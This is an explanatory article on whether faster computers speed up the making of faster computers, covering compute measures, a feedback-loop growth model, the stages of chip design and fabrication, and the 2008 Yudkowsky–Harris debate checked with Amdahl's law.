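# Do Faster Computers Help Build Faster Computers? How Computing Power Compounds

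## What is the difference between having fast computers and being able to make faster ones?

A Chinese supercomputer called LineShine has ranked first since June 2026 on the list that TOP500 (2026) publishes twice a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, meaning the combined calculating capacity of chips for artificial intelligence.

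Having fast computers today, or being able to make them, doesn't settle who will be able to build the better computers of ten years from now. Computers do help people make better computers. Engineers use them to design chips, factories use them to control production, AI systems that run on them now do some of the research, and the income from running them pays for more of them. If these effects are strong, computing power compounds, and whoever has a lot of it today will get further ahead of everyone else. If they are weak, having a lot of hardware today gives its owner little advantage in building better hardware later. Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on how strong these effects are.

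### Transistors, chips and fabs

A transistor is an electrical switch so small that billions of them fit on a piece of silicon the size of a fingernail. Transistors are wired together into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers, and the finished piece of silicon is called a chip. The main chip in a laptop carries out many kinds of instructions in quick succession. An AI accelerator is less flexible but can do a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time, which make up most of the work of training or running an AI model. The most common type of accelerator is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, sells a GPU called the H100, which analysts use as the standard for comparing other accelerators.

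A fab is a factory that makes chips. It builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, then cuts the wafer into dies, the bare individual chips. An AI accelerator also needs very fast memory and a packaging step that joins the memory and the dies into one unit. Both are hard to get, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks them along with the wafers.

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady interval. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip-maker Intel, published it in 1965 with a doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Many writers extend the law to computing power in general. For example, a 2018 blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) stated it as growth in computing power of 60% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. This is a different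 claim, because extra transistors make a computer faster only if someone finds a design that uses them. Moore's law is also not a law of nature. It describes what the industry achieved but doesn't explain how.

### What "computing power" can mean

The phrase covers at least four quantities, and a lead in one can go with a deficit in another.

The TOP500 ranks individual computers by speed, measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) per second. According to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), LineShine reached 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second, on a test that involves solving a large system of linear equations at high precision. A computer's measured speed depends on the test. AI models tolerate less precise arithmetic, and on a mixed-precision test LineShine came fourth with 7.92 exaflop/s, less than half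 the score of El Capitan, the American machine it had displaced from the top of the main list. The ranking also doesn't cover every computer. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* put El Capitan, as of May 2025, at less than a quarter of the performance of Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and isn't in the TOP500's first ten.

Serial speed is how fast a machine performs steps that must follow one another. LineShine gets its total speed from 13.79 million cores, the parts of a processor that each work through their own instructions. Those cores run at 1.55 gigahertz, or 1.55 billion ticks per second, which is slower than many laptops. Dividing the total speed by the number of cores and then by the tick rate gives about 100 operations per core per tick, so even a single core does most of its work in parallel. A calculation in which every step needs the previous step's result would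 probably finish no sooner on the world's top-ranked supercomputer than on a good laptop.

Price-performance is the number of calculations per second that a dollar of hardware buys. It can improve without any machine getting faster. If the price of a chip halves, a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy twice as many. A very fast machine can also have poor price-performance, because a government can choose to pay more per calculation to have the fastest computer.

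The total stock of compute is the combined capacity of all the machines that a company, a country or the world has. Because chips differ in speed, adding them up requires choosing a common unit. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI progress, divides a chip's peak number of low-precision (8-bit) operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

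How fast computing power appears to grow depends on how it is measured. Running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, strains a chip's memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for these demands. By that index, the world's capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 by the usual count of 8-bit operations, according to a November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Claims that computing power compounds should therefore specify which quantity is compounding and use it consistently.

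### Running, designing and manufacturing

Eni, an Italian oil and gas company, owns the sixth and eighth fastest computers on the TOP500, but nobody expects it to produce the next generation of chips. AMD designed the processors in Eni's machines, and the computer maker HPE supplied the systems.

Operating computers means buying or renting them, finding the electricity and keeping them busy with useful work. Designing a chip means deciding what its billions of transistors will do and how the wires between them run. Manufacturing it means producing that design in large numbers with few enough defects. These abilities mostly belong to different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent the vast majority of their chips from cloud companies. Nvidia designs chips that account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, but owns no factory that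 could make them. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns, and MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists the Dutch company ASML as their only supplier.

Some companies have two of these abilities. Google designs accelerators and operates them on a vast scale, though it also leaves fabrication to others. These abilities are divided between countries too. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country in Stanford HAI's figures, but TSMC makes most of the chips in its AI data centres.

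A large stock of compute guarantees its owner only the first of these abilities. How much it helps with design or manufacture is an empirical question, and it could easily help a lot with one and hardly at all with the other.

### A gain that happens once, and a gain that feeds itself

Suppose a team of chip designers gets computers twice as fast and finishes its next chip a month early. So far, this is a single gain. It becomes a feedback loop only if the designers use the new chip in their own computers to finish the following chip sooner, and keep doing this with each new chip. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distinguished a single gain from sustained recursion in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008).

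However, finding a feedback loop does not establish much, because what matters is how strong it is. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define a feedback loop as a system whose outputs today become its inputs tomorrow, and add that most technologies arguably have one. CITP gives the example of a savings account at 1% interest. The interest earns interest and the balance grows exponentially, but the loop is too weak to give the owner a "wealth explosion".

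Economists measure this kind of strength with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% more compute lets a design team test 0.5% more designs, and that testing 1% more designs makes chips improve 0.2% faster. The two elasticities are 0.5 and 0.2. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so 1% more compute makes chips improve about 0.1% faster (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). When every elasticity in a chain is below 1, the product is smaller than the smallest of them, so long chains tend to be weak.

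The contributions from separate routes add, so if AI research contributed another 0.3, the total would be 0.4. This total, called the loop strength, is the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the level already reached rises by one percent. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for algorithmic efficiency (how little compute it takes to train an AI system to a given level of ability), but the same arithmetic applies to hardware.

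### The growth rule

In symbols, with S for computing power, t for time and p for loop strength:

dS/dt = kS^p

The left side is the computing power a builder adds per unit of time. The constant k stands for everything else that affects the pace, such as staff, money and skill. Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, kS^(p−1). As S increases, this rate falls if the exponent is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive.

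When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as S rises. Cunningham and colleagues call this case "fizzling out", although computing power keeps rising. With p = 1/2, for instance, it ends up growing roughly as the square of time. When p equals 1, the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential, like the savings account. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises with S, with no outside help. Under the formula, S would then become infinite at a finite date, which is impossible for real machines, so something has to lower p or k before then.

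A loop can also be much weaker than p = 1/2. CITP considered a machine whose rate of improvement rises only with the logarithm of the level already reached, and found that growth over a time T would go as T log T, barely faster than linear. It supported this possibility with computer chess, where ratings rose almost linearly for over 30 years while the underlying computing capacity grew exponentially. The mathematics is right, but chess is weaker support than it looks, because equal steps on the rating scale CITP used multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by equal factors. A linear rise in ratings is therefore exponential growth in those odds. Whether returns diminish can depend on the scale used, which is another reason to define S before arguing about p.

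### Two builders, four to one

In a simple example, two builders have the same k and p and never trade or copy each other. The leader starts with 4 units of computing power and the follower with 1. To stay four times ahead, the leader must add computing power four times as fast as the follower. At the start it adds power 4^p times as fast, which is twice as fast if p is 1/2, four times as fast if p is 1, and sixteen times as fast if p is 2.

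With p = 1/2, the square root of S rises by kt/2. At kt = 16, the leader's square root has risen from 2 to 10 and the follower's from 1 to 9, so their values of S are 100 and 81. With p = 1, both values of S grow by the same factor over any period. With p = 2, 1/S falls by kt. At kt = 0.2, the leader's 1/S has fallen from 0.25 to 0.05 and the follower's from 1 to 0.8, so their values of S are 20 and 1.25.

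| Loop strength p | kt | Leader | Follower | Lead ratio | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any (start) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 100 | 81 | 1.23 | 19 |
| 1 | 2 | 29.6 | 7.4 | 4 | 22.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 20 | 1.25 | 16 | 18.75 |

(The values of kt are not comparable between rows, because k has different units for each p.)

In the middle case, which people tend to get wrong, faster computers do help build faster ones, and both builders grow exponentially. The gap between them grows from 3 units to 22, but the lead ratio stays the same. Exponential growth alone does not widen that ratio; for two isolated builders with equal k, it widens only if the loop strength is above 1. The absolute gap is a poor guide to the ratio because it grows in all three cases, including the one where the follower has almost caught up in proportion.

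The delay between the two is no better as a guide. The follower takes the same path as the leader and reaches each level after the same delay. With p = 1/2, that delay is kt = 2. The follower takes that long to grow from 1 to 4, the leader's starting level, and it reaches 100 at kt = 18, while the leader reaches it at kt = 16. A two-year lead therefore stays a two-year lead, but how much it is worth depends on loop strength.

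Cunningham and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that puts the elasticity "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. In the rule's terms, such an industry can sustain steady exponential growth only if k keeps rising, which it does because research effort keeps increasing. A constant growth rate could come from p = 1 and a fixed k, or from a much weaker loop and a growing number of engineers, and the growth curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

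### What the rule omits

In practice, a follower can copy the leader by reading its published research, hiring its engineers or taking its products apart, and so avoid repeating the leader's failed attempts. In the rule, copying would give the follower a higher k, and it can shrink a lead even when p is 1 or more.

Countries also trade, so they can have computers without being able to make them. A country without a single advanced fab can fill its data centres from abroad if it has the money and the sellers are willing. Some chips get through even when sellers are unwilling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. The range is wide because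 smuggling is hard to measure, but even the low end is substantial. Trade can also preserve a lead if the leader sells to everyone except its closest rival.

The rule also combines all the other inputs into a constant, k. Suppose that a new chip takes six months of computer simulation followed by six months of fabrication and testing. Making the simulation ten times faster cuts the year to about six and a half months. Even infinitely fast simulation would only cut it to six, and any further reduction would require faster fabrication or testing. Cunningham and colleagues make the same argument about AI training, where a "growth spurt" in the part that AI can improve stalls once the part it cannot improve makes up most of the cost. On this view, p changes over time, and may be high for a while, even above 1, then drop as another input becomes scarce.

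Physical limits also lower the loop strength. A process that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, however much computing power anyone devotes to it. The leader reaches such a limit first, and a follower who later reaches the same limit draws level, however strong the loop was before then.

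## Which steps in making a new chip need computing power, and which do not?

A leading-edge chip begins as a list of things it should do. Architects choose the chip's main parts and how they share the work. Logic engineers describe those parts in a specialised programming language, and verification engineers check the description for errors. Software turns the description into transistors and wires and decides where each one goes. Other programs prepare the masks, the patterned plates that shape the light when a fab prints each layer of the circuit. The fab needs these masks before it can start processing wafers into millions of identical chips. The software for the design steps is called electronic design automation (EDA), and the moment when the finished design goes to the fab is called the tape-out.

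Companies rarely publish their schedules, so all durations are rough. *Week 12*, Reddi and Tschand's notes for a Harvard course on AI and hardware, estimates how long the design stages take. For the time in the fab, *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) relies on a 2021 account by the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body.

| Step | Rough duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
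| Architecture, logic design and checking | 3–6 months per attempt | Engineers' work and computing |
| Placing and wiring the circuits | 2–4 months per attempt | Computing and engineers' work |
| Correcting the masks | Up to about a month | Computing |
| Processing wafers | 14–20 weeks for advanced chips | Physical processes and queues |
| Building a new fab | Several years | Construction and equipment |

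The design rows give the time for one attempt. Reddi and Tschand put the whole design cycle at two to three years, which is long enough for several attempts.

### Simulating and checking the logic

Before anyone designs a circuit, architects simulate the whole chip. A program imitates a proposed design running typical software and counts the clock ticks each task takes. The computing required is roughly the number of designs multiplied by the length of the test software and the level of detail. Reddi and Tschand mention 10^14 possible configurations, of which a team can thoroughly explore perhaps 10 to 20 per generation. Faster computers let architects screen many more candidates in simulation, but a thorough test requires a layout, which comes months later.

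Checking the logic is harder still, because the number of situations to check grows much faster than the chip. A circuit's state is the set of values in its memory cells, and each added one-bit cell doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with 300 cells has 2^300 states, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, and a large chip has many millions of cells. No computer can try them all, so engineers simulate a sample of situations and prove some properties mathematically. Wang points out that a passing simulation shows only how the circuit behaved in the runs the engineers chose, and that a proof covers only the property someone wrote down.

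Verification has no natural end, so a team stops when it judges the remaining risk acceptable or when it runs out of time. With more computing power, it can finish the same tests earlier or run more tests in the same time. Chips are getting more complicated, which is a strong reason to run more tests.

Software simulation is also far too slow for some tests, such as starting an operating system on the new chip. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the finished chip runs at 2 billion ticks per second and a simulator manages 1,000. Simulating one second of the chip's operation then takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. An emulator is faster because it loads the design into special hardware, often programmable chips whose circuits engineers can rearrange. If an emulator runs at a million ticks per second, the same test takes about half an hour. Larger designs need more emulator hardware,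 because the whole circuit has to fit into it. Emulators are also a direct case of computers helping to build computers, since their own chips must be large and advanced. Wang mentions FireSim, a system that makes this kind of simulation available through the cloud, so a team may not need to own the hardware.

All this computing has not made most chips work the first time. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents working on non-programmable chips reported a first version good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Most needed several versions. The study's executive findings add that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects run late. Siemens sells verification tools, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. The survey also relies on reports from 604 participants, and Siemens warns that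 it doesn't establish why the success rate fell. Still, a result this low suggests that designers could use more checking than they have now.

Extra computing power can also save time in steps that don't need it. An error that survives until the first silicon can require new masks and another pass through the fab, which takes months and costs millions of dollars, according to Reddi and Tschand. If more simulation catches that error earlier, the project avoids months of wafer processing, even though the processing itself is no faster. This may be the most valuable use of extra computing power in a chip project, but the survey gives no way to estimate how often it happens.

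### Placing and wiring the circuits

Placement software gives every block of the circuit a position on the die, and routing software connects the blocks through 10 to 15 layers of metal. A modern chip can have billions of connections. There are too many possible layouts to compare them all, so the software improves a layout step by step.

Parts of a chip that need to communicate within one tick of its clock have to sit fairly close together, because signals take time to travel. Reddi and Tschand give the example of a chip that runs at 3 gigahertz, so one tick lasts 333 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), of which about 250 are usable. If a signal has to pass through ten logic gates that take 150 picoseconds in total, 100 remain for the wires. At about 10 picoseconds per millimetre, the signal can travel 10 millimetres at best, and detours around other circuits reduce the safe distance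 to 5–7 millimetres. By comparison, a large GPU die covers up to 800 square millimetres, so it can be about 28 millimetres across.

Engineers often discover only during layout that some signals don't arrive within one clock tick. They can then lower the clock speed, spread the work over more ticks, or return to the architecture and start again, five to ten months after they began. Wang notes that changing one line of the logic description can disturb the timing of a large part of the chip if that line affects a signal that goes to many places.

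Computing power speeds up the placement program itself. DREAMPlace, which runs established placement methods on GPUs, is 10 to 100 times faster than programs for ordinary processors, according to Reddi and Tschand. But it shortens the two to four months of physical design by much less, because the chip still has to be wired and checked for timing and power, and engineers still have to choose the settings and interpret the results. Using fast placement earlier would probably help more, because architects would learn that a layout is impossible before spending months on the logic.

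### Simulating the physics of a transistor

A chip-maker also needs to know how a single transistor will behave before building one. It works this out while developing a new manufacturing process, years before most of the chips that will use the process appear.

Stettler and Krishnapura (2016), in *Moore's Law*, explained why computing needs had grown so much at Intel, where both were senior technologists. Until about 2006, an engineer could represent a transistor as a flat diagram, divide it into small blocks of silicon and apply classical physics. A desktop workstation finished the calculation in minutes or hours. Newer transistors have three-dimensional shapes, and the future ones Intel was studying were so small that one stray atom could distort the current. To simulate these, engineers had to represent individual atoms and solve the Schrödinger equation, which describes the wave behaviour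 of electrons.

A basic result of such a simulation is a curve that relates the voltage on a transistor to the current through it. In one example, Stettler and Krishnapura estimate that computing a ten-point curve would take nearly 15 years on a single processor core and about a day on 20,000 cores.

Fifteen years is about 131,500 hours. If 20,000 cores could divide the work perfectly, they would finish in about 6.6 hours, but the real calculation took about a day, nearly four times as long. Rounding in "nearly 15 years" and "about a day" could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. In such a simulation, cores have to exchange intermediate results and wait for the slowest among them, and some steps cannot be divided at all. Amdahl's law gives the limit that indivisible steps impose. Just 17 hours or so of indivisible work, out of more than 131,000, would account for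 the whole gap. Even at 27% of perfect efficiency, the 20,000 cores did the work of about 5,500, which was enough to make an otherwise impractical calculation routine.

Intel built a supercomputer with 31,104 cores for this purpose. In June 2015 it ranked 81st on the TOP500, at 834 trillion operations per second, about 2,600 times slower than LineShine. It was a small part of Intel's computing capacity for chip design, which Stettler and Krishnapura reported had grown 46-fold since 2004, to approximately 130,000 servers with a million cores in total.

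Over roughly the same period, by their figures, the number of transistors in an Intel processor rose ninefold, from 150 million to as many as 1.35 billion on the newest process. Design computing therefore grew about five times as much as the transistor count. The comparison depends on which chip is used, because Intel's largest processor at the time, built on an older process, had 5.5 billion transistors, 37 times as many as the 2004 chip. Computing capacity also depends on how many chips a company designs at once. With either chip, though, the computing needed for design grew at least as fast as the transistor count.

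Stettler and Krishnapura called the relationship between supercomputers and Moore's law "symbiotic", because advances in each support advances in the other. They worked for Intel, which sells the processors they praised, and their article reads partly as an advertisement. The calculation about the transistor curve is still good evidence that Intel couldn't have done this kind of simulation on workstations, but it doesn't show that bigger computers brought new transistors to market sooner, and the article gives no example of that. Intel later lost its manufacturing lead despite its computing power.

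### How fast the design workload has grown

Intel's later figures show the same growth continuing. *IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the company's IT department, reports that demand for design computing grew by about 30% a year from 2009 to 2024, or about 50-fold overall. It also reports that design engineers run more than 308 million computing jobs every week, about 500 per second, and that the system that assigns these jobs draws on over 427,000 servers around the world.

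Each job takes between a few seconds and several days. Engineers can run thousands of independent tests at once, so they finish the set sooner with more servers. But a single job that takes three days on one machine will still take three days if Intel buys ten times as many of the same machine. To shorten it, Intel needs processors with higher serial speed or software that can divide the job.

From 2010 to 2024, the capacity of Intel's design computing environment grew 35-fold, but total spending on it rose by only 33% because the cost per unit of computing fell by 96%. Cheaper and faster processors must explain a large part of that fall, although the unit cost also covers staff, buildings, storage and networks, where Krishnapura and colleagues report savings too. Better chips therefore helped Intel design the next ones. If the unit cost had not fallen, a 35-fold increase in capacity would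 have required 35 times the spending, and Intel would presumably have simulated far less.

But the figures don't show that design became 35 times faster, or even twice as fast. Much of the growth went into keeping up with harder designs. Krishnapura and colleagues do claim that better-matched servers made product design and validation 25–30% faster, and Intel (2025) lists a 19-week reduction in the design cycle before first silicon among its headline achievements. Both are Intel's claims about its own products or staff. That list doesn't give the length of the original cycle, so we can't tell whether 19 weeks is a tenth of it or a third. Intel reports that it used 90% of its computing capacity in 2024, which suggests that its engineers would use more if they had it.

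### Correcting the lithography masks

A fab prints a circuit by shining light from a mask onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive material. The finest features are so small that light spreads around them, so corners come out rounded, lines come out short, and neighbouring shapes interfere with each other. Computational lithography compensates for this by distorting the mask. A program simulates the pattern a mask would print, compares it with the intended pattern, moves the edges of the shapes on the mask, and repeats until the simulated print is close enough.

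The work grows with the number of layers and the number of shapes in each. It also grows as features shrink, because the program has to model the light more accurately and account for more neighbouring shapes. Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's computing capacity for tape-out, which includes preparing masks, rose 631-fold from about 2005 to 2024. That is about 40% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years, the same pace as Moore's law.

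Nvidia has published the best-known industry-wide figures for computational lithography, the calculation of mask patterns, but it sells both GPUs and cuLitho, a software library for running these calculations on them. In 2024 Nvidia claimed that a typical set of masks for one chip could take 30 million or more hours of processor time, and that the industry used tens of billions of such hours a year. DatacenterDynamics quoted an Nvidia speaker who called computational lithography the largest single computing workload in the semiconductor industry.

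Thirty million processor-hours take 750 hours, or about a month, when spread evenly over 40,000 processors. If the figure counts hours on individual cores, 40,000 servers with 64 cores each would finish in about half a day. The month is therefore closer to an upper limit for a fab with that much equipment, although a fab that prepares masks for many customers can't devote all of it to one chip.

Nvidia's claims about the speed of cuLitho have changed. In its first announcement, which Moomoo reposted, Nvidia named TSMC, the lithography-machine maker ASML and the chip-design software company Synopsys as partners. It promised to improve performance by up to 40 times and said that 500 of its H100 systems could do the work of 40,000 systems with ordinary processors. By October 2024, when TSMC was moving the software into production, Nvidia had lowered its figure from 500 systems to 350. Wang cites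 reports by Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that specific mask calculations ran 40 to 60 times faster.

In June 2026, however, Nvidia (2026) described the benefit at TSMC as a 20–50% improvement in "cost effectiveness or cycle time" over ordinary processors, at the same cost of ownership. Quartz (2026) attributed the figures to both companies.

The two sets of numbers probably measure different things. A single GPU system costs much more than an ordinary server, so replacing over a hundred servers with one system doesn't make the calculation a hundred times cheaper. Speeding up selected calculations also speeds up the complete production workflow by a smaller factor. The 2026 figure holds the cost of ownership constant, so it is the better guide to what TSMC gains from buying GPUs for this task. That gain is useful but a small fraction of the original promise. These are vendor figures, and the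 phrase "cost effectiveness or cycle time" doesn't specify which of the two improved or by how much.

According to the same announcement, GPUs make TSMC's chemistry simulations for new semiconductor materials 50 times faster on average. Such simulations can narrow down the candidate materials. TSMC then has to test on real wafers whether the remaining ones work in a factory, and this testing doesn't run on a GPU.

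### Processing wafers and raising yield

Once the masks are ready, machines in the fab deposit a thin film on the wafer, print a pattern on it, etch away the unwanted material and clean the wafer, then repeat these steps for the next layer. An advanced chip goes through thousands of process steps, including measurements and inspections.

Wang cites industry figures that put wafer processing at about 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. The figures date from 2021, so they may not match today's fabs, but they are plausible. A wafer that passes through 1,000 steps in 14 weeks spends less than two and a half hours on each, including the time it waits for a free machine. Films grow and chemicals react at rates that a faster computer doesn't change.

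Computers can reduce some of the waiting. Nvidia says that TSMC uses GPUs to help schedule production, and reports "notable improvements" in productivity without giving a number. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI in fab operations with 3–5% higher equipment throughput in selected applications. He adds that such a gain does little to speed up delivery of a particular chip if the improved machine wasn't the bottleneck. For example, if wafers spend most of their time queueing for lithography, a faster etching step mostly gets them into that queue sooner.

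The first wafers from a new process also contain many faulty chips. The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−AD), where A is the area of a die and D is the average number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), 45% of large, 8-square-centimetre dies have no defect. Halving the defects raises this to 67%, so the fab produces about 50% more good chips from the same wafers and machines.

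To raise yield, engineers look for the cause of the defects, adjust the process and check the result. Software helps a lot with finding the cause. TSMC uses Nvidia's software to relate hundreds of thousands of process parameters to the quality of the result, and AI to sort images of defects that are only nanometres wide. Checking an adjustment, however, requires processing new wafers. If a full pass through production takes 14 to 20 weeks, engineers can complete only about three consecutive passes in a year. They learn faster by running experiments in parallel and inspecting wafers before the chips are finished. Better analysis can make each experiment more informative, so that fewer are needed, but it can't shorten the time it takes to process the wafers.

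Testing finished chips takes more time. Wang divides these tests into checking whether the design works, screening every manufactured chip for defects, and qualifying the product for reliability. Faster computers can help engineers choose tests and trace errors, but to test reliability, engineers must also expose real chips to heat and electrical stress, and much of the information comes from running the chips for long periods.

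### Delivering machines and building fabs

Making more chips than existing fabs can handle takes even longer, because new fabs must be built. TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024, about four and a half years later. Much of that time goes into getting permits, constructing the building, setting up supplies of extremely clean air, water and chemicals, and installing equipment. In 2024, TSMC said it planned to invest more than $65 billion in three fabs at the site, an average of over $20 billion each.

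An extreme ultraviolet lithography machine costs well over $100 million, and customers typically wait more than a year for delivery. ASML, which makes these machines, depends on specialised companies for the mirrors and lasers. ASML can use computers to design a better machine or plan production, but the optical company still has to polish the mirrors, and workers have to assemble the machine, ship it and set it up again in the fab. Even a factory's computer systems take time to install. Krishnapura and colleagues count it as a success that Intel meets a 13-week target for deploying them 95% of the time.

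A company with an enormous data centre therefore can't use it to skip most of this work. It could simulate a fab in detail and avoid some expensive mistakes, as TSMC hopes to do with a virtual factory it is exploring with Nvidia's software. But it would still have to build the fab, wait for deliveries and produce the first wafers, with delays at each step that depend on materials, machines and people.

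A step in chipmaking can require computing power without determining how long the whole process takes. Stettler and Krishnapura argued that without supercomputers, continuing Moore's law "would become impossible", and they may well be right. Mask correction also depends on computing power, and a modern fab couldn't print a working chip without it. But the strength of the feedback depends on what happens when computers get faster, not on what would happen without them. If a fab receives its corrected masks a week earlier, it can start a week earlier, but its wafers will still take 14 to 20 weeks.

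## How much sooner would the next chip arrive if its designers had much faster computers?

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky took the doubling time of Moore's law to be 18 months and asked how it would change if Intel's engineers in 2008 had to do all their work on computers from 1998. He guessed that it would lengthen to about 19 months. If they instead had computers from 2018, sealed so that they could use the machines but learn nothing from the technology inside, he guessed that it would shorten to about 17 months.

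The sealed computers are like a windfall. Someone who reinvests half of any money they find will earn more every year after finding $10,000. The same windfall would hardly change the later income of someone who buys a single $100 bond each year whatever happens. Yudkowsky asked how much a windfall of computing power would speed up progress. He thought it would be "way off base" to expect a doubling every 1.8 months, and just as wrong to expect the old computers to slow progress to the number of transistors the industry was adding each year in 1998.

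If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 100-fold in ten years. Cutting the doubling time from 18 months to 17 makes progress about 6% faster. If that speedup requires 100 times the computing power, the elasticity is about 0.012, so giving chip designers faster computers would add almost nothing to the loop strength. Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel and invited corrections from people who had.

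### Tyler's and Harris's replies

Yudkowsky had attributed to Tim Tyler, one of his regular commenters, the view that progress in chips already contributes to further progress because chip engineers use computers. Tyler denied having put it that way but was willing to defend the view. He agreed that Intel's chips have only a minor direct effect inside Intel. But he argued that they also help people who write design software, people who design other parts of computers and people who publish useful things on the internet, and that Intel's engineers use what all of them produce.

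Tyler was right that the thought experiment leaves this out, and the full effect is probably larger than the direct one. But most of these benefits also reach Intel's competitors, who can buy the same chips and software, so the whole industry could progress faster without its leader getting further ahead. Tyler also took steady technological progress as a sign that the loop was working. This is weaker evidence, because growing research effort could produce the same progress.

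Jed Harris had worked at Intel, where he spent two years in the area that develops manufacturing processes. He thought more computing power sped up progress, and that the relationship was probably "close to linear". One of his reasons was that a chip's speed depends on its critical paths, the routes through the circuit where signals take longest. Engineers find these by simulation, and a more realistic simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins.

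When Yudkowsky asked for a number, Harris estimated that design cycles would run hundreds of times faster with computers from ten years ahead. That is hard to believe for a whole chip project, because a new chip still spends 14 to 20 weeks in the fab and engineers still have to decide what to change after each simulation. But Harris also assumed, conservatively, that manufacturing processes wouldn't develop any faster, since developing them takes so many physical experiments. Because the process determines how many transistors fit on a chip, the sealed computers would leave the doubling time of transistor counts at 18 months, an even smaller effect than Yudkowsky guessed. Harris expected Intel to use the faster simulations for more radical designs instead, such as chips that use far more of their transistors at once.

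So the two men disagreed mostly about design, and much less about Moore's law in its original sense.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which limits what extra cores can do for a simulation, also gives a way to check guesses like these. The argument behind it, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl presented in 1967, applies to any job in which only one part gets faster. If a fraction f of the total time goes to that part, and the part becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

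1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the denominator, 1 − f is the fraction of the time that doesn't change, and f/s is what remains of the fraction that gets shorter. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f).

Suppose a chip project lasts 36 months and spends 20% of that time waiting for computers. The 20% is invented, since companies don't publish the real figure. The same formula covers slower computers, for which s is less than 1.

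| Speed of the computers | Waiting for computers (months) | Everything else (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| 10 times faster | 0.72 | 28.8 | 29.5 |
| Unchanged | 7.2 | 28.8 | 36 |
| 10 times slower | 72 | 28.8 | 100.8 |
| 100 times slower | 720 | 28.8 | 748.8 |

Making the designers' computers ten times faster would save about six and a half months. Any further increase in speed would save at most another three weeks. But if their computers were 100 times slower than they are now, the project would take 62 years.

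Faster computers can save at most the time the project now spends waiting for them, while slower ones can add any amount of delay. This is why Intel can depend completely on its computers and still gain little from faster ones.

### Testing both halves of the guess

Yudkowsky guessed that computers 100 times faster would cut the doubling time from 18 months to 17, and that computers 100 times slower would lengthen it to 19. Under Amdahl's law, these two guesses are inconsistent. The first implies that engineers spend about one of the 18 months waiting for computers. If computers were 100 times slower, that wait would grow to about 101 months, and the doubling would take about 118 months, or almost ten years. For the doubling to take only 19 months, the original wait would have to be about seven hours out of the 18 months.

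With worse machines, Intel would adapt rather than run the same simulations and wait ten years for the results. Yudkowsky expected it to link many old computers into clusters, at a cost that would still be an insignificant share of its income. Harris thought that with hundreds of times less computing power, Intel would leave wider safety margins, release new designs much more slowly and probably switch earlier to chips made of many simple cores.

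Some work would also be hard to spread over a cluster. Yudkowsky said that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem on old hardware, and after reading Harris's comments he said he'd had no idea how heavily Intel relied on such simulations. The 19-month part of his guess is therefore probably much too low, though nobody knows by how much.

Yudkowsky's 17-month guess is better supported. If engineers spent 20% of the time waiting for computers, the sealed computers would cut 18 months to 14.4. That is a bigger gain than he guessed, but still far from a doubling every 1.8 months. Amdahl's law could understate the gain because it assumes that engineers do the same work as before, only faster. Extra simulation that saves a pass through the fab, for example, shortens the part that the formula treats as fixed.

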